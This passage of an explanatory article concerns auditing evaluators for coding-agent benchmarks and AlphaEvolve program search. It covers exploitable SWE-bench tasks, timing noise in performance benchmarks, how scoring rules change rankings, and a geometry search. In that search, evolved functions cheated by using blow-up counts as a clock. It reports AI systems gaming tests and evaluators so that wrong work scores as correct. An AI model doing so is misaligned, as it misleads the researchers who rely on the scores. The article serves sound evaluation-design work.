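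The share of tasks that can be exploited may also be much higher than the share of real submissions that are wrong. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, language-model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong. Twelve is a lower bound, because the reviewers were strict and left other cases unresolved.

New tests need checking as well. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the SWE-bench exploits, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. In a run without that check, an LLM judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. A good test must pass on the correct solution and fail on the exploit, and an auditor can check both by running it.

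### Replaying 740 reference solutions

An evaluator can also fail to measure a real improvement reliably. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* shows how often this happens by replaying 740 reference patches, including some from a third benchmark, SWE-fficiency. The researchers ran each patch three times on each of the four machines, then applied each benchmark's own rule for a valid task.

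| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference always faster than the original | Always valid | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a speedup. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2x on every test chosen for a task. SWE-Perf requires statistical evidence of a gain above 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to be more than twice the normal variation between runs.

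SWE-Perf's timings varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but most of its reference patches barely change the running time, so even small variations can hide the gain. One likely reason the gains are so small is that SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, which developers wrote to check correctness and which may hardly use the code the patch speeds up. A search agent scored on such a task would mostly select programs that ran fast by chance.

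Requiring a task to pass all twelve replays is strict. A task with an independent 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. Some of the excluded tasks would probably be usable if researchers timed each program several times.

Researchers setting up a program search can do the same on a smaller scale by timing the starting program and a known improvement several times on the machines they plan to use. If the evaluator's timings don't reliably distinguish the two programs, the researchers need a heavier workload or more repeated timings before the search begins.

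### When the scoring rule picks the winner

The same study examined eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite order. The GPT-5 submission ranks seventh of the eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

GSO's score is the share of tasks solved, with no partial credit for smaller speedups. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on task $i$ by the reference's speedup to get a ratio $r_i$. The score over $N$ tasks is the harmonic mean:

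$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}.$$

An agent that matches the reference on all 498 tasks scores 1. Suppose it fails one task on which the reference made the program 1,000 times as fast. A failed patch counts as no change, so the ratio is 0.001 and the score is

$$\frac{498}{497 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.33.$$

One failure therefore removes two-thirds of the score. In the real submissions, the ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the denominator. When the researchers raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank. The agent in the example would score 0.998 under that change.

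When the researchers applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of disagreements fell from nine to six, so the scoring rule explains only some of the difference between the leaderboards. Either rule can be reasonable. For example, a heavy penalty for the worst failures makes sense if a single very slow program would do serious harm. Before a long search, designers can score a few trial programs under several reasonable rules. If the winner depends on the rule, they need to decide which rule best matches what they want.

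### A perfect score on 71 singularities

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem and audited the evaluator between runs. The problem concerns singularities, which are points where a curve or surface isn't smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps falling. When Bérczi wrote, nobody knew a general ranking function for number systems in which adding up some prime number of 1s gives 0.

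AlphaEvolve wrote functions that computed a rank from 26 measurements of a singularity, with 3 as the prime. The evaluator simulated up to 30 blow-ups and recorded a violation if the rank went five steps without reaching a new low. In the first few runs, some functions cheated by using signals that changed with time, such as the number of components that earlier blow-ups had added. A function can lower the rank at every step by using such a count as a clock, whatever happens to the singularity. To prevent this, Bérczi restricted the functions to a fixed set of measurements of the current state.

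After 24 hours, a later run produced a function with no violations on any of the 71 test singularities. Bérczi then used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a counterexample:

$$z^3 + x^{12} + y^6 + w^9y^4 + x^9y^8w^{10}.$$

The function's rank is a list of five numbers, compared in order, as letters are when words are alphabetized. On this singularity, the second number reached 915 and later rose to 999. The third and fourth numbers improved, but the second is compared before them, so the rank went five steps without a new low.

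The 71 tests had limited variety. Twenty-three of them use only three polynomials, mostly with the terms reordered, because term order can affect which blow-up the simulator selects. The tests also include no multivariable term with a degree (the sum of its exponents) above 20, while the last term of the counterexample has degree 27.

Bérczi added the counterexample and 28 other singularities to the tests and restarted the search from the old function. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had a function with no violations on any of the 100. This is the same kind of evidence as the earlier 71 out of 71, because the search had again used every test case. Bérczi conjectures that the new function holds more widely. New singularities chosen after the search would test that better.

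### What an audit can miss

Exact arithmetic and hard constraints can prevent some exploits before anyone has thought of them. Finding the rest depends on the auditor's imagination and effort. The maintainers of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks in the new version, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and found exploits in 23. A report that an audit found no exploits is more useful if it includes which model attacked the benchmark, how many attempts it made and what it could see.

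Repairs also make earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. Under Yu and colleagues' stricter tests, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and from first place to fifth, with the same patches. Even a smaller repair can change the ranking. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to the same benchmark and corrected the code that read the test results, which changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents, previously at 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

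If maintainers keep the submitted patches, they can rescore them all with the new tests. In a program search, rescoring shows which of the old programs are still valid. It doesn't show what the search would have found with the repaired evaluator, because the agent would have chosen different parents and written different programs. To compare two search agents fairly after a repair, researchers have to run both again.

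When researchers repair the evaluator during a run, programs already in the database keep their old scores, so a gamed program can still rank first and become a parent. The researchers therefore have to rescore the whole database before they continue, or start a new run.
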